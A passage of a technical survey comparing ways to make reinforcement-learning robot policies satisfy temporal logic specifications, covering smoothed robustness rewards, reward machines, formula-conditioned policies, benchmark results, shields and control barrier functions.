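Methods that train on gradients, such as those that use a differentiable simulator, need a smooth score. The minimum and maximum have kinks where two parts tie and respond to only one part everywhere else. The usual substitutes are

softmin(x₁, …, xₙ) = −(1/k) ln(e^(−kx₁) + … + e^(−kxₙ))

softmax(x₁, …, xₙ) = (1/k) ln(e^(kx₁) + … + e^(kxₙ))

The soft minimum lies below the true minimum and the soft maximum above the true maximum, each by at most (ln n)/k. This error can flip the sign of the robustness value, a problem Varnai and Dimarogonas warn of for smooth approximations in general.

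With k = 10, a run that gets 5 centimetres inside B and stays 5 centimetres clear of D satisfies both parts of the formula, but the soft minimum of 0.05 and 0.05 is −0.019. The opposite error, a positive score for a run that violates the formula, is more harmful. Suppose the robot parks 0.2 metres short of B for ten seconds while a program samples its position ten times a second. The soft maximum of 100 values of −0.2 is −0.2 + (ln 100)/10, or 0.26. "Eventually B" gets a positive score even though the robot never reached B, and waiting longer would raise the score.

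With k = 100 the score is −0.15 and the sign is right again, but a large k brings masking back. In the running example, with scores of −0.2 and 0.4, the soft minimum rises at a rate of 0.35 per metre of extra clearance from D when k = 1, but only 0.002 when k = 10. However, k = 1 also gives a score of −0.64, while the true minimum is −0.2. One option is to replace the soft maximum with the weighted average Σ xᵢe^(kxᵢ) / Σ e^(kxᵢ), which never exceeds the true maximum. If every "not" directly precedes a predicate, a positive score then proves that the formula is true at the sampled instants, though a true formula may still score below zero.

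### Why robustness is not a per-step reward

Robustness is a minimum or maximum over a whole run rather than a sum of rewards for single steps, and it can't be computed until the run is over. Aksaray and colleagues also point out that the right action can depend on the time and the history, which a Markovian policy doesn't have access to. Suppose the robot is at x = 2 and must reach the region x > 3 before time T. With one step left it should head straight for the region, but at the start of the run it may do better to go elsewhere first. If it must also stay in the region for a while, the right action depends on how long it has been there.

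The simplest reward is the robustness itself, given at the last step. It is graded, but still only one number for a hundred or more actions. Meng, Chen and Fan (2025), in *TGPO*, trained a point robot on ten STL tasks with this reward. The robot satisfied the formula in only 12% of tests, even though its input included the time and flags for its progress.

Aksaray and colleagues include recent history in the state. Their formulas have the form G φ or F φ with a time limit, where φ can be evaluated from the last τ positions. They then replace the objective with an approximation that gives a reward at every step, and bound the resulting loss. Such a replacement is possible because, for a single run, increasing the soft maximum is equivalent to increasing the sum of e^(kxᵢ), and the algorithm needs a sum. The drawback is that the number of states grows quickly with τ. A grid of 16 cells has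 up to 4,096 histories of three steps and up to about a trillion of ten, although a robot that moves only between neighbouring cells can't produce most of them.

*Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Spatiotemporal Tasks using Symbolic Automata* (Balakrishnan, Jakšić and colleagues, 2023) compares this method with one that keeps the automaton and adds distances to it. Each edge of the automaton carries an inequality such as x ≥ 4. The shaping potential is the distance from the robot to the region where a useful edge applies, plus the distances between the remaining regions. On a 6 × 6 grid with a deadline of about 15 steps, the distance-based reward was the quickest to produce a policy that always succeeded. The history method came second, with unstable results. Shaping from the automaton's states alone did no better than a reward for success, because the automaton doesn't change state until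 the robot reaches the next region.

### Rewarding the change in robustness

Krsmanović and Finkbeiner (2026), in *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning*, pay for robustness as the robot gains it. At each step t their program computes Φ_t, the robustness of the run so far, and gives the reward

r_t = α(γΦ_t − Φ_(t−1))

The intermediate terms cancel as in potential-based shaping, but here the last potential stays in the sum, and the policy maximises it. With γ = 1, the paper's default, the total is α times the difference between the final and initial robustness.

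For "eventually B", Φ_t is the best value of μ_B so far. Suppose the robot starts 3 metres from the edge of B, moves to 2.5 metres, backs off to 2.8 and then advances to 2. With α = 1, its rewards are 0.5, 0 and 0.5. The robot gets a reward whenever it comes closer to B than it has been before, and no penalty for moving away.

The specification is a tree with STL formulas at its leaves. A sequence node splits the run in two at the best possible point and scores the first part on one child and the second on the other. A parallel node requires at least M of its children to hold, so "three of these five targets" takes one node, whereas an LTL formula would have to list the combinations. Other nodes express alternatives and repetition. The delivery task is a parallel node that requires both of its children, the sequence "A, then B" and the leaf G ¬D.

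This reward fails after a safety violation. For "always", Φ_t is the worst value so far, so once the robot has been 0.5 metres deep in D, nothing it does afterwards can improve the score. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner therefore add a penalty for every step inside a forbidden zone, proportional to depth. They add a second shaping term, built from the scores of all the children of a parallel node, to counter masking. They also train in stages, starting with the leaves and moving up to larger subtrees once the policy does well enough.

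They trained each method with 20 random seeds for two million steps. Three of the tasks take place on small grids: visit red then blue, do that three times over, and reach a target among obstacles. In a fourth, a point mass moves through continuous space to a target and must avoid hazards. These are the average success rates for their method and four of the baselines:

| Reward | Red then blue | Three rounds | Grid with obstacles | Continuous with hazards |
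|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior tree, in stages | 100% | 99% | 85% | 64% |
| Robustness, no stages | 100% | 100% | 74% | 0% |
| Limit-deterministic automaton | 95% | 40% | 45% | 14% |
| Automaton-based curriculum | 50% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Success only | 2% | 0% | 38% | 0% |

Both robustness rewards beat the automaton rewards on the ordered tasks, but this doesn't show that they can replace the automaton's memory. On an open 5 × 5 grid, a policy can satisfy both formulas without memory by driving round a loop that passes through red and blue.

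The hazard task shows which parts of the reward mattered. Without the penalty for each step in a hazard, success was 0%. With the penalty but no stages it was 37%, and with both it was 64%. That average covers very different outcomes, since eight of the 20 policies succeeded at least 90% of the time and two never did. The reward was also sensitive to its settings. Changing γ to 0.995, which matches the learning algorithm's discount factor and the formula for the return in their proofs, brought success on this task down to zero. (The proofs include a lower bound on the satisfaction probability, which is loose when outcomes are random.)

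There is little evidence that the extra term fixes masking. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner switched it off for parallel nodes that contain a safety formula, and both of their tasks with parallel nodes contain one. When they switched it on in a side experiment, success rose from 85% to 89% on the grid and from 64% to 70% in continuous space. With standard errors of five to nine points, these gains could easily be due to chance.

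### Reward machines with deadlines

To meet a deadline, the policy must know how much time is left, which an ordinary automaton state doesn't record. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) translates STL into an automaton with a clock. For example, a rule might require a robot to return to a zone within one second whenever it leaves. Each departure starts a new copy of the automaton with its clock at zero. That copy ends in an accepting state if the robot returns in time and in a rejecting state otherwise, while the original stays ready for the next departure.

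The labels are soft, as in the LTL rewards that Bozkurt developed earlier with Belta and Lin. In one example, the zone runs from x = 3 to x = 5, and a robot at x = 3.1 counts as 60% inside. The other 40% of the weight splits equally between the original copy and a new copy with a running clock. Accepting states then hold 80% of the weight, so the robot earns 0.08 instead of the full 0.1. The policy receives the list of copies and clocks as extra input. Several deadlines can run at once and the list can grow without limit, so the program keeps at most 50 entries and treats any further weight as lost.

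Bozkurt and colleagues tested this on a cart-pole and four simulated robot arms and hands, with five seeds each. The easier formula required a signal to go above 3 and then below −3 while staying between −6 and 6. The harder one also required the signal to return to the middle within 30 steps each time. They compared their machine with policies that received the last 5, 50 or 500 signal values, and with a recurrent network. Every baseline's reward at each step was the robustness of the run up to that point.

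On the easier formula, the reward machine soon satisfied the specification every time, and the baselines matched it only on one robot arm, Fetch. On the harder formula, the baselines did much worse, while the machine stayed at or near the best possible success rate. A version with hard yes-or-no labels succeeded almost as often as the soft one, though usually with smaller margins. In these tasks, then, grading the predicates improved the safety margin more than the success rate. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the machine's memory from that of its reward, because no baseline combined that memory with a robustness reward.

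*On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) keeps a small hand-written reward machine and uses STL formulas as the events that change its state. Because a formula may still be undecided, the program computes an interval that must contain its final robustness. If the robot has ten seconds left to reach B and has so far come within 0.2 metres of it, the robustness of "reach B in time" lies between −0.2 and 1, the value at the centre of the disc. The machine can change state as soon as the lower or upper end of the interval crosses a threshold.

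The cart-pole experiment by Gómez Ruiz and colleagues isolates what an STL event can add. The cart had to go left to region A, then right to region B, and stay there with the pole upright. It earned a reward of 1 per step at first, 2 after reaching A, and 10 in B. Some policies kept collecting 2 per step and never left the left side. The researchers then added a second machine that ends the episode if the cart stays on the left for 300 steps in a row, starting between steps 100 and 200. All ten training runs with this machine reached a total reward of about 3,000, while some of the ten without it got stuck at around 800. The formula targets a known failure, so somebody has to notice the failure before writing it.

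They also trained an agent to fetch a key and open a door on grids of several sizes. On the largest, 12 × 12, it needed 27 steps on average, while plain PPO averaged 926 because most of its runs never learned the task. But plain PPO did not receive the machine's state or its reward for picking up the key, and the events were as simple as "has the key". The result therefore supports reward machines more than it supports STL.

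### Fixing the route or the timetable first

If someone decides in advance where the robot should be at each moment, the reward no longer needs any history. Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, do this with a spatiotemporal tube, a region that moves and changes size over time. A program builds the tube so that any run that stays inside it satisfies the formula. For the delivery task, it could be a ball that travels to A, and then around D to B. If the ball has centre c(t) and radius r(t), the reward is

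k(r(t) − distance from the robot to c(t))

With k = 1 and a radius of 0.5 metres, a robot 0.3 metres from the centre receives a reward of 0.2, and one 0.9 metres away receives −0.4. The policy needs only the current time as an extra input.

When the tube is a box, the reward is the sum of the margins in each dimension. Every margin affects the reward, which avoids masking, but a positive reward no longer means that the state is inside the box. A state that is 0.1 outside the box in one dimension and 0.5 inside it in another gets a reward of 0.4 if the weights are equal. Even when the tube is a ball, the policy maximises the total reward over the run, so it can make up for a short excursion by staying close to the centre at other times.

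Jagabathula and colleagues trained policies for a wheeled robot, a cart-pole and a simulated spacecraft. The policies stayed within motor limits, which an earlier tube controller for the spacecraft had exceeded. The cart-pole briefly left its tube during the two seconds when the cart had to be between 4 and 5. The researchers present its recovery as an advantage over controllers that break down at the tube's edge, but accept that leaving the tube could cause a collision elsewhere. They plot example runs but report no success rates, so we can't compare tubes with the other remedies. A tube also fixes the route and timetable before training starts, so a robot that can't keep to them may fail a task it could have done another way.

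TGPO, the method of Meng and colleagues, sets only the times, and can change them. It breaks the formula into conditions to reach at a given time and conditions to maintain over an interval. The delivery task becomes "be in A at τ₁", "be in B at τ₁ + τ₂" and "stay out of D for the first minute", where τ₁ and τ₂ are each between 0 and 30 seconds. Once TGPO has picked values for them, say 20 and 25 seconds, the robot has an ordinary list of goals. It gets a reward for being close to the current goal, bonuses for reaching each goal and for finishing, a penalty for entering D, and a final reward based on the robustness of the whole run.

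The policy takes the timetable as an input, so one network learns to follow many of them. During training, the program draws some timetables at random, reuses some that led to high robustness, and picks others using the critic, a network that estimates the total reward from a given start and timetable. After training, the program uses the critic to choose the timetable. In one task, a four-legged robot had to visit two regions in either order and avoid an obstacle. The critic gave high values to two separate groups of timetables, one for each order, and the policy could carry out both.

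Meng and colleagues tested the methods on ten formulas in each of five environments, with seven seeds. On a simple point robot, TGPO succeeded in 88% of tests and the history method of Aksaray and colleagues in 84%. The history method did far worse in the other four environments. TGPO reached 86% on a simulated quadrotor and 62% on a four-legged robot, where most alternatives stayed below 10%. A method that followed the gradient of a smoothed robustness score did well on a robot arm, succeeded much less often on the quadrotor and failed completely on the four-legged robot, probably because the simulator's gradients were poor approximations there. The comparison favoured the baselines, because each had ten attempts per test and kept the one with the highest robustness, while TGPO had only one attempt.

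In their ablations on the point robot, rewarding robustness at the end of the run gave the 12% success rate mentioned earlier. Adding the penalty for broken constraints raised this to 47%, and adding the distance to the current goal raised it to 85%. The full method reached 89%. But the distance reward depended on memory. Without the progress flags, success fell from 85% to 48%, and without the time as well it fell to 11%. A graded distance helps a great deal once the policy has information about which distance currently matters, which the robustness of the whole formula doesn't provide.

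Using only random timetables gave 80%, compared with 54% for only the critic's choices and 61% for only past successes, presumably because training on either of those settled too early on a few timetables. TGPO does not handle every STL formula. It leaves out "or", which would need an extra choice between branches, and patrol rules such as "always return to A within ten seconds", which would need a separate time variable for each moment the rule applies. Meng and colleagues tested at most five time variables.

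## Third view: give the formula to the policy as an input

A policy trained with a reward built from an automaton or from robustness learns to follow only one formula. If the delivery robot must now visit B before A, or keep out of a second zone, someone has to write a new reward and train the robot again, which can take millions of steps. The alternative is to train one network on many formulas, with the current formula as part of its input, so that it also learns to follow formulas it has never seen. A user can then specify a new task by writing its formula, without retraining the network.

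The best argument for this approach is the number of possible tasks. In *LTL2Action*, Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to visit letters on a grid in several sequences that it could interleave. There are more than 5 × 10³⁹ such tasks, far too many to train a policy for each. They used LTL rather than English because a program can generate any number of formulas and check whether a run satisfies them. For English instructions, people have to build a large training set and matching reward functions by hand.

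### Rewriting the formula after every step

LTL2Action rewrites the formula after each step so that it always describes what the robot still has to do. The operation, called progression, comes from earlier work on planning. It takes the current label and applies one rule per operator, where prog(φ) stands for the rewritten φ:

- An atomic proposition becomes "true" if the label contains it and "false" otherwise.
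- ¬φ becomes ¬prog(φ), and φ₁ ∧ φ₂ becomes prog(φ₁) ∧ prog(φ₂).
- X φ becomes φ.
- φ₁ U φ₂ becomes prog(φ₂) ∨ (prog(φ₁) ∧ (φ₁ U φ₂)).

In the version of the delivery task where the ban on D ends at delivery, the formula is ¬D U (A ∧ (¬D U B)). It doesn't change while the robot is on open floor. When the robot enters A, the formula becomes (¬D U B) ∨ (¬D U (A ∧ (¬D U B))). Any run that satisfies the second half also satisfies the first, so a simplifier reduces this to ¬D U B. When the robot then enters B, the formula becomes "true" and the robot earns a reward of 1. If it enters D before reaching B, the formula becomes "false" and the reward is −1. The episode ends in either case.

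The remaining formula serves the same purpose as an automaton state. Vaezipoor and colleagues prove that a policy given only the current state and the remaining formula can achieve as much reward as the best policy that sees the whole history.

The original delivery formula permanently bans entering D, so after the delivery it becomes G ¬D. This never turns into "true", so the robot can lose a point by entering D but can never earn one. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) notes more generally that the reward restricts LTL2Action to guarantee formulas.

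The policy needs the formula as a list of numbers. LTL2Action represents the formula as a tree, with operators at the branches and propositions at the leaves. A graph neural network gives every node a list of numbers and repeatedly updates each node from its children. After a few rounds, the list at the root encodes the whole formula, and the policy receives it alongside the observation. Each training episode uses a new random formula. The graph neural network can also be pretrained in a simple environment with no spatial layout, where each action makes one proposition true.

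In their own tests, the tree encoder earned an average total reward of 0.98 out of a possible 1 on avoidance tasks nested up to six levels deep, compared with up to three in training. An encoder that read the formula as a string of symbols scored 0.42. The tree encoder did worse when tasks had extra parallel parts, scoring 0.57 with up to three, compared with up to two in training.

### Encoding automata or sequences of subgoals

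Two formulas can have the same meaning but different trees, and a network that takes trees as input has to learn that they are equivalent. RAD-embeddings, which Yalcinkaya and colleagues introduced in 2024, encodes automata instead. Its graph network runs over an automaton's states and transitions, and it trains on randomly generated automata before any policy uses it. A task with several parts remains a set of small automata joined at a common root, so "visit ten zones in any order" takes ten automata with two states each instead of one with 1,024. The automata only handle finite traces, so RAD-embeddings can't represent patrols.

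DeepLTL (Jackermeier and Abate, 2025) and GCRL-LTL (Qiu, Mao and Zhu, 2023) break the automaton into paths that lead to an accepting state and keep returning to one. Each move along a path gives a subgoal with a label to reach and a set of labels to avoid. For the delivery task, the path is "reach A, avoid D", then "reach B, avoid D", then stay out of D forever.

DeepLTL encodes the sequence of subgoals as the policy's input, so the policy can plan ahead, for example by entering A on the side nearest B. The policy trains on random sequences that gradually get harder, up to a fixed length. GCRL-LTL instead trains a policy to reach individual goals and searches the automaton for a good order in which to pursue them.

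### One subgoal at a time

GenZ-LTL, which Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025) introduced in *One Subgoal at a Time*, gives the policy only the current subgoal. In ZoneEnv, the robot has a separate laser scan for each colour of region. GenZ-LTL replaces these with two scans, one of the region to reach and one with the distance to the nearest forbidden region in each direction.

For the delivery robot, the first scan shows A and the second shows D. When the robot reaches A, the program moves the automaton to its next state and puts B in the first scan. The network's input doesn't need to identify the zones or the delivery task. The network handles a formula with twelve subgoals as twelve short problems like those it was trained on.

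The merged scans also keep the input small. A plain encoding of one subgoal takes n + 2ⁿ bits for n propositions, which is 20 bits for ZoneEnv's four colours and 4,108 for twelve letters. But merging only works if the sensors separate the propositions and measure each in the same way.

GenZ-LTL also treats avoidance differently. If entering D only subtracts a point from the reward, a policy may risk entering it to deliver faster. GenZ-LTL instead uses a function h that is positive in forbidden states and zero or negative elsewhere, and learns to predict V_h, the highest value of h that the policy will meet from the current state onwards. Training maximises the reward subject to V_h ≤ 0 wherever some policy can achieve that, and minimises V_h elsewhere. In practice the algorithm uses a penalty whose weight depends on the state. The trained robot can still enter a forbidden zone, because what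 Guo and colleagues call a hard constraint is hard only as a training objective.

When the automaton allows several subgoals, the program picks the one with the best predicted balance of reward and safety. If that subgoal takes the robot much longer than any subgoal took in training, the program tries another.

Vaezipoor and colleagues had already argued against policies that see only the next step. In their example, one room contains a blue and a red square, another contains a blue and a green square, and each door locks behind the agent. The task is equally likely to be "blue, then red" or "blue, then green". An agent told only to go to blue can't know which room to choose, so it succeeds half the time. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that because their method solves the subgoals greedily, it can fail on a formula that another policy could satisfy.

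### SpecRLBench

The same four researchers released SpecRLBench in April 2026 to compare these methods. It has 19 environment variants, based on three settings:

- LetterWorld is a grid with twelve letters, each of which appears twice. The agent has 75 steps.
- In ZoneEnv, the robot is a simple point robot, a two-wheeled car or a four-legged "ant", and it has 1,000 steps.
- Arm has coloured regions in the space around a seven-jointed robot arm. The formula constrains either the gripper alone or the gripper and the arm together.

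The two navigation settings place their letters or zones at random in each episode. Some variants limit the agent's view, let the zones move, or put several robots in one arena.

Guo and colleagues trained all five methods for 15 million steps, with policy networks of the same size and the same reward of 1 for reaching a subgoal and −1 for entering a forbidden region. They used five random seeds and ran each policy 100 times per seed. "Familiar" formulas come from the training distribution, while "unfamiliar" ones have new structures or longer sequences. A typical familiar formula in ZoneEnv requires the agent to reach magenta while avoiding green and yellow, then reach blue while avoiding green. One unfamiliar formula requires five visits and forbids green during the first two and yellow during the fourth.

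These are the success rates on familiar and then unfamiliar formulas:

| Method | LetterWorld | ZoneEnv | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 0.59 → 0.01 | 0.58 → 0.04 | 0.37 → 0.00 |
| GCRL-LTL | 0.76 → 0.66 | 0.85 → 0.63 | 0.90 → 0.82 |
| RAD-embeddings | 0.91 → 0.79 | 0.92 → 0.69 | 0.96 → 0.75 |
| DeepLTL | 0.83 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.71 | 0.98 → 0.95 |
| GenZ-LTL | 0.98 → 0.94 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 1.00 → 1.00 |

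The main difference between the methods is how much of the formula the network has to interpret. A new formula gives LTL2Action a tree with a shape that was absent from its training, and gives DeepLTL a longer sequence than any it was trained on. GenZ-LTL's network gets the same kind of input as before. This difference can't fully explain the results on unfamiliar formulas, because GCRL-LTL's policy also pursues one goal at a time and still drops by 22 points in ZoneEnv. Most of its failures on those formulas were timeouts (26% of runs) rather than violations (11%). The unfamiliar formulas are longer but the time limit is the same, so a slow policy can run out of time even if it is following the formula correctly.

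LTL2Action's poor performance is hard to reconcile with its earlier results. It scored 0.59 on familiar formulas in LetterWorld, although its developers had reported almost perfect scores on the same kind of grid. The formulas in the two studies differ, and 15 million steps may be too few for a network that has to learn the meaning of whole formulas. In 2021, LTL2Action also beat a policy that saw only the next step. The result here is the reverse, and in each study the researchers' own method performed better.

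For tasks that never end, Guo and colleagues tested three methods on formulas that combine a permanent ban with one of three patterns. "Response" requires the robot to follow a visit to one region with a visit to another, "recurrence" requires it to keep visiting several regions forever, and "persistence" requires it to settle permanently in one region. The table shows how often the robot broke the ban.

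| Task | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld, response | 47% | 21% | 1% |
| LetterWorld, recurrence | 56% | 37% | 3% |
| ZoneEnv, response | 44% | 32% | 5% |
| ZoneEnv, recurrence | 46% | 34% | 4% |
| ZoneEnv, persistence | 23% | 17% | 4% |
| Arm, response | 20% | 6% | 1% |
| Arm, recurrence | 25% | 6% | 0% |
| Arm, persistence | 18% | 3% | 0% |

This is the best evidence for training on avoidance as a constraint. GCRL-LTL and DeepLTL use a threshold to decide when an action is too risky, and the right threshold varies from formula to formula. Still, the rates are for finite runs. If a robot has the same small chance of entering D every hour, it will almost surely enter D in an endless run.

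A robot can also have a low violation rate while accomplishing very little. On the arm's persistence tasks, every method averaged fewer than two visits to an accepting state per run, whereas GenZ-LTL averaged about 8,000 in ZoneEnv. The arm avoided the forbidden regions but apparently didn't stay in its target region.

Success fell and violations rose when Guo and colleagues replaced the point robot with the car or the ant, replaced lasers with a camera, limited the agent's view or made the zones move. They also put policies trained alone into a shared arena, where a central program assigned subgoals and nothing checked for collisions. GenZ-LTL completed 69 to 80% of the finite tasks there, and the other two methods completed 44 to 63%.

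The coloured zones don't test the locked-door objection. On an open plane, going to the wrong blue region first takes longer but rarely makes the task impossible, so a short-sighted policy loses little. The program also gets the exact truth values of the propositions from the simulator, and the robots never grasp anything. Every formula uses propositions from training, so the experiments don't test whether a robot trained on four colours could handle a fifth.

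### Robots that take images and formulas

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a large network that takes camera images and an English instruction and produces robot movements. English is often vague about distances and deadlines, so *Logic-VLA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds an STL formula as an input to an existing model, π0.5. The instruction specifies which places in a warehouse a simulated drone should visit, and the formula adds requirements on the drone's position over time.

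They first trained a graph encoder to predict the robustness of a flight under a formula. The model takes the encoder's output as an input alongside images and language. They then fine-tuned the model in two stages. First, they trained it to imitate flights that satisfied the formula. Then they trained it on pairs of flights with the same instruction and similar starting points, so that it learned to prefer the flight that satisfied the formula over the one that violated it. An extra loss term kept the model from getting worse at imitating the good flight while it learned to reject the bad one.

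| Formulas | Satisfaction before | Satisfaction after | Task success before | Task success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 41.3% | 82.0% | 90.5% | 89.0% |
| New numbers | 50.0% | 74.8% | 93.9% | 92.2% |
| New structure | 56.8% | 82.0% | 89.3% | 87.5% |

Satisfaction rose by between 24.8 and 40.7 percentage points, and task success fell by at most 1.8 points. Training the model to maximise a smoothed robustness score instead reduced task success far more. On seen formulas, satisfaction reached 78.8% with the stronger of two settings, but task success fell to 45.0%, presumably because the drone kept increasing its margin after satisfying the formula.

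The test of new structures covers only three held-out templates. All the predicates are thresholds on the drone's coordinates, so no formula refers to anything in the images. Many formulas must also be easy, since a drone that never saw them satisfied about half.

The formula is only another input to the network. Training makes actions that satisfy it more likely but does not rule out violations. After training, Logic-VLA still violated the formula in 18 to 25% of flights.

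GraF-VTA, by Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), illustrates how often a network can fail to satisfy its formula. The model takes images, the robot's state and the tree of an STL formula that contains no coordinates, so it must find the objects in the images. It generates a path, follows the first part and replans from new images. With a simulated car, it satisfied 17% of 128 formulas in a single attempt. With 1,024 attempts per formula, it satisfied 64% at least once. If every attempt at every formula had a 17% chance of success, a few dozen attempts would have satisfied nearly all of them, so the failures must be concentrated in formulas that the model almost never satisfies.

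Liu and colleagues point out that the higher figure measures coverage and doesn't show that the robot could pick the right path itself. They also swapped two object numbers in the formula while keeping the images fixed. In the simplest environment, the network's attention moved towards the newly named object. With a robot arm, and with a four-legged robot in a maze, attention hardly shifted towards it on average.

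A second model with the same first author gives the policy formulas instead of English. *Beyond Natural-Language Instructions* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that this switch alone lowered performance. On CALVIN, a benchmark in which a robot arm attempts chains of five subtasks, an off-the-shelf vision-language model completed an average of 3.49 subtasks with English and 2.69 with formulas. After pretraining on robot data with formulas and extra training on what the formulas mean, it completed 3.80. A control with the same data and formulas but no extra training completed 3.58.

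In CALVIN, the policy receives one subtask at a time, so these scores measure reliable execution more than skill at handling temporal structure. A test with 128 new formulas for a robot arm is more relevant. The pretrained model succeeded on 19% of the formulas with one attempt and 60% with the best of 256, compared with 4% and 37% for the model that received English. Each policy was trained only once, so part of the difference may be due to chance.

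*STeP* (Torshizi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) keeps the formula out of the policy network. A vision-language model translates the English instruction into STL, and a program splits the formula into stages, including every permanent constraint in each one. A conventional controller then searches for movements with high robustness. A monitor follows the run and, after a failure, sends the violated requirement and its margin back to the language model so it can replan.

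On 49 manipulation tasks with added constraints, STeP completed the task without a violation 80% of the time, compared with 14% for SmolVLA, an ordinary VLA model, and 20% for a version of STeP that replaced the STL formula with a cost function. Both versions of STeP read the exact positions of the objects from the simulator, but SmolVLA did not, so the comparison between the two versions is better evidence that the formula helps. On a real arm, STeP also outperformed the cost-function version, by up to 45 percentage points. However, the controller looks only 1.6 seconds ahead, so a later deadline has little effect on its movements until it may be too late to meet it.

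## Fourth view: enforce or verify the formula outside the network

Putting the formula into the reward or the network's input makes satisfaction more likely but does not guarantee it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet* that training may settle on a poor solution, and that a policy that satisfies the formula on every training run may still fail from a starting point not seen in training. A short test can also miss rare failures. In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024) trained a robot to reach targets among unknown obstacles. It succeeded in 98.1% of runs and collided in 1.2%. At that rate, a robot that makes 100 independent trips has a 70% chance of at least one collision.

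The fourth view therefore uses the formula in a filter on the robot's actions or in a verifier of the finished policy. An engineer can prove a filter correct without understanding the network's weights, but a verifier must analyze them directly, which limits it to smaller problems.

### Shields

A shield is a program that blocks or replaces unsafe actions. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) brought the idea to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. One of their examples is a 100-litre hot-water tank, where a policy opens and closes the inflow valve to save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds. The method has four steps:

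1. An engineer writes an abstract model, a coarse finite description of everything the environment might do. Here it says that an open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second and that 0 to 1 litres per second flow out. It leaves out the heater's energy use, which the policy has to learn.
2. A program combines the model with an automaton for the safety formula. The result is a safety game, in which the system picks actions and the environment responds in any way the model allows. The program starts with all the safe states and repeatedly deletes those where every action could lead outside the remaining set. The states left at the end form the winning region.
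3. In each state, the shield allows exactly those actions that keep the game in the winning region whatever the environment does.
4. The shield either gives the policy a list of allowed actions, or lets it choose freely and overrides a forbidden choice.

The game for the tank has 602 states. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds and can let in six litres, so a tank at 94 litres might overflow before the valve could close.

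Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shielded system never violates the safety formula and always has an allowed action, provided the environment behaves as modeled. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment consistent with the model could turn it into a violation. The network can be any size because it isn't part of the game. But if the environment does something the model excludes, the system wins the game by definition, so the guarantee no longer applies.

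A model of a robot with momentum must include more than its position. Suppose the delivery robot is three cells from D, moves three cells per step, and can reduce its speed by only one cell per step. It will move two cells, then one, and end up in D, whereas a robot standing still in the same cell is safe. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) studies rules about speed, acceleration and higher derivatives. It proves that a shield for a rule on the k-th derivative must in general store k positions, including the current one. An acceleration limit requires two positions, so a map of 1,000 cells gives a million possible histories. The paper's faster algorithm solves the speed limit first and discards every history that breaks it before handling the acceleration limit.

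### Rough models and missing models

Reinforcement learning is attractive partly because it needs no model, but shielding requires one. Defenders of shielding reply that the model can be much simpler than the environment. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models only the features that matter to the safety formula. The user sets a maximum risk, and the shield blocks actions above it. If every action is above the maximum, the shield allows the least risky ones, so the policy always has an available action, but in this case the action exceeds the maximum risk.

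For continuous states, *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) divides the state space into a grid and uses simulations to estimate which cells the system can reach from each cell. A simulation can miss a rare transition, so the result is weaker than a proof about the original system. Finer grids are more precise but take more storage, and the tool compresses the finished shield into a decision tree. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) divides a problem into smaller models and computes their shields in parallel, but still lists scaling as a weakness of the method.

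Other researchers accept a probabilistic guarantee. Goodall (2024), in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, accepts one for continuous control tasks in the Safety Gym simulator. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) uses data to build a shield that, given an initial safe set, keeps the next state in a safe set with probability at least 1 − ε. If ε = 0.001, multiplying this bound over 1,000 steps gives a lower bound of about 37% on the probability of staying safe throughout.

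### Making "eventually" happen

A shield blocks an action if no later action could prevent a violation. No finite run violates F A, so an ordinary safety shield would let the robot circle on open floor forever.

Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, extend shielding to such formulas. Their shields use strategy templates, which restrict the policy's moves without fixing a single route. A template can forbid some moves and require others to occur repeatedly if the robot keeps returning to the same place. The shield works on an already trained policy, and the user can adjust how strongly it interferes. Anand and colleagues tested it on a mobile-robot benchmark. Such a shield can guarantee that the robot eventually gets to A, but the formula sets no deadline.

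A deadline makes the problem easier. If the robot must reach A within 30 seconds, there is a last moment at which it can still get there in time, so a safety shield can enforce the deadline. Control barrier functions use the same idea in continuous space.

### Control barrier functions

Instead of listing safe states, the engineer chooses a function b(x) that is zero or positive exactly in the safe set. The controller may take an action only if

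db/dt + α(b) ≥ 0

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, for example α(b) = pb. Let b be the robot's distance from the edge of D, and let p be 1 per second. Two metres from D, the robot may approach at up to 2 metres per second, and half a metre away at up to 0.5. At the edge it may not approach at all. Since b can shrink no faster than e^(−pt), it never becomes negative.

If the action enters the equations of motion linearly, the condition is a linear inequality in the action. A computer can then find the allowed action closest to the network's proposal by solving a small quadratic program at each step. This requires no grid, but the engineer needs the equations of motion and a suitable b.

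Most robots cannot change speed instantly. If the action sets the acceleration, it doesn't appear in db/dt, so the condition has to move up one derivative. Define ψ = db/dt + p₁b and require dψ/dt + p₂ψ ≥ 0. For a robot at distance d that heads for D at speed v, the acceleration towards D may then be at most

p₁p₂d − (p₁ + p₂)v

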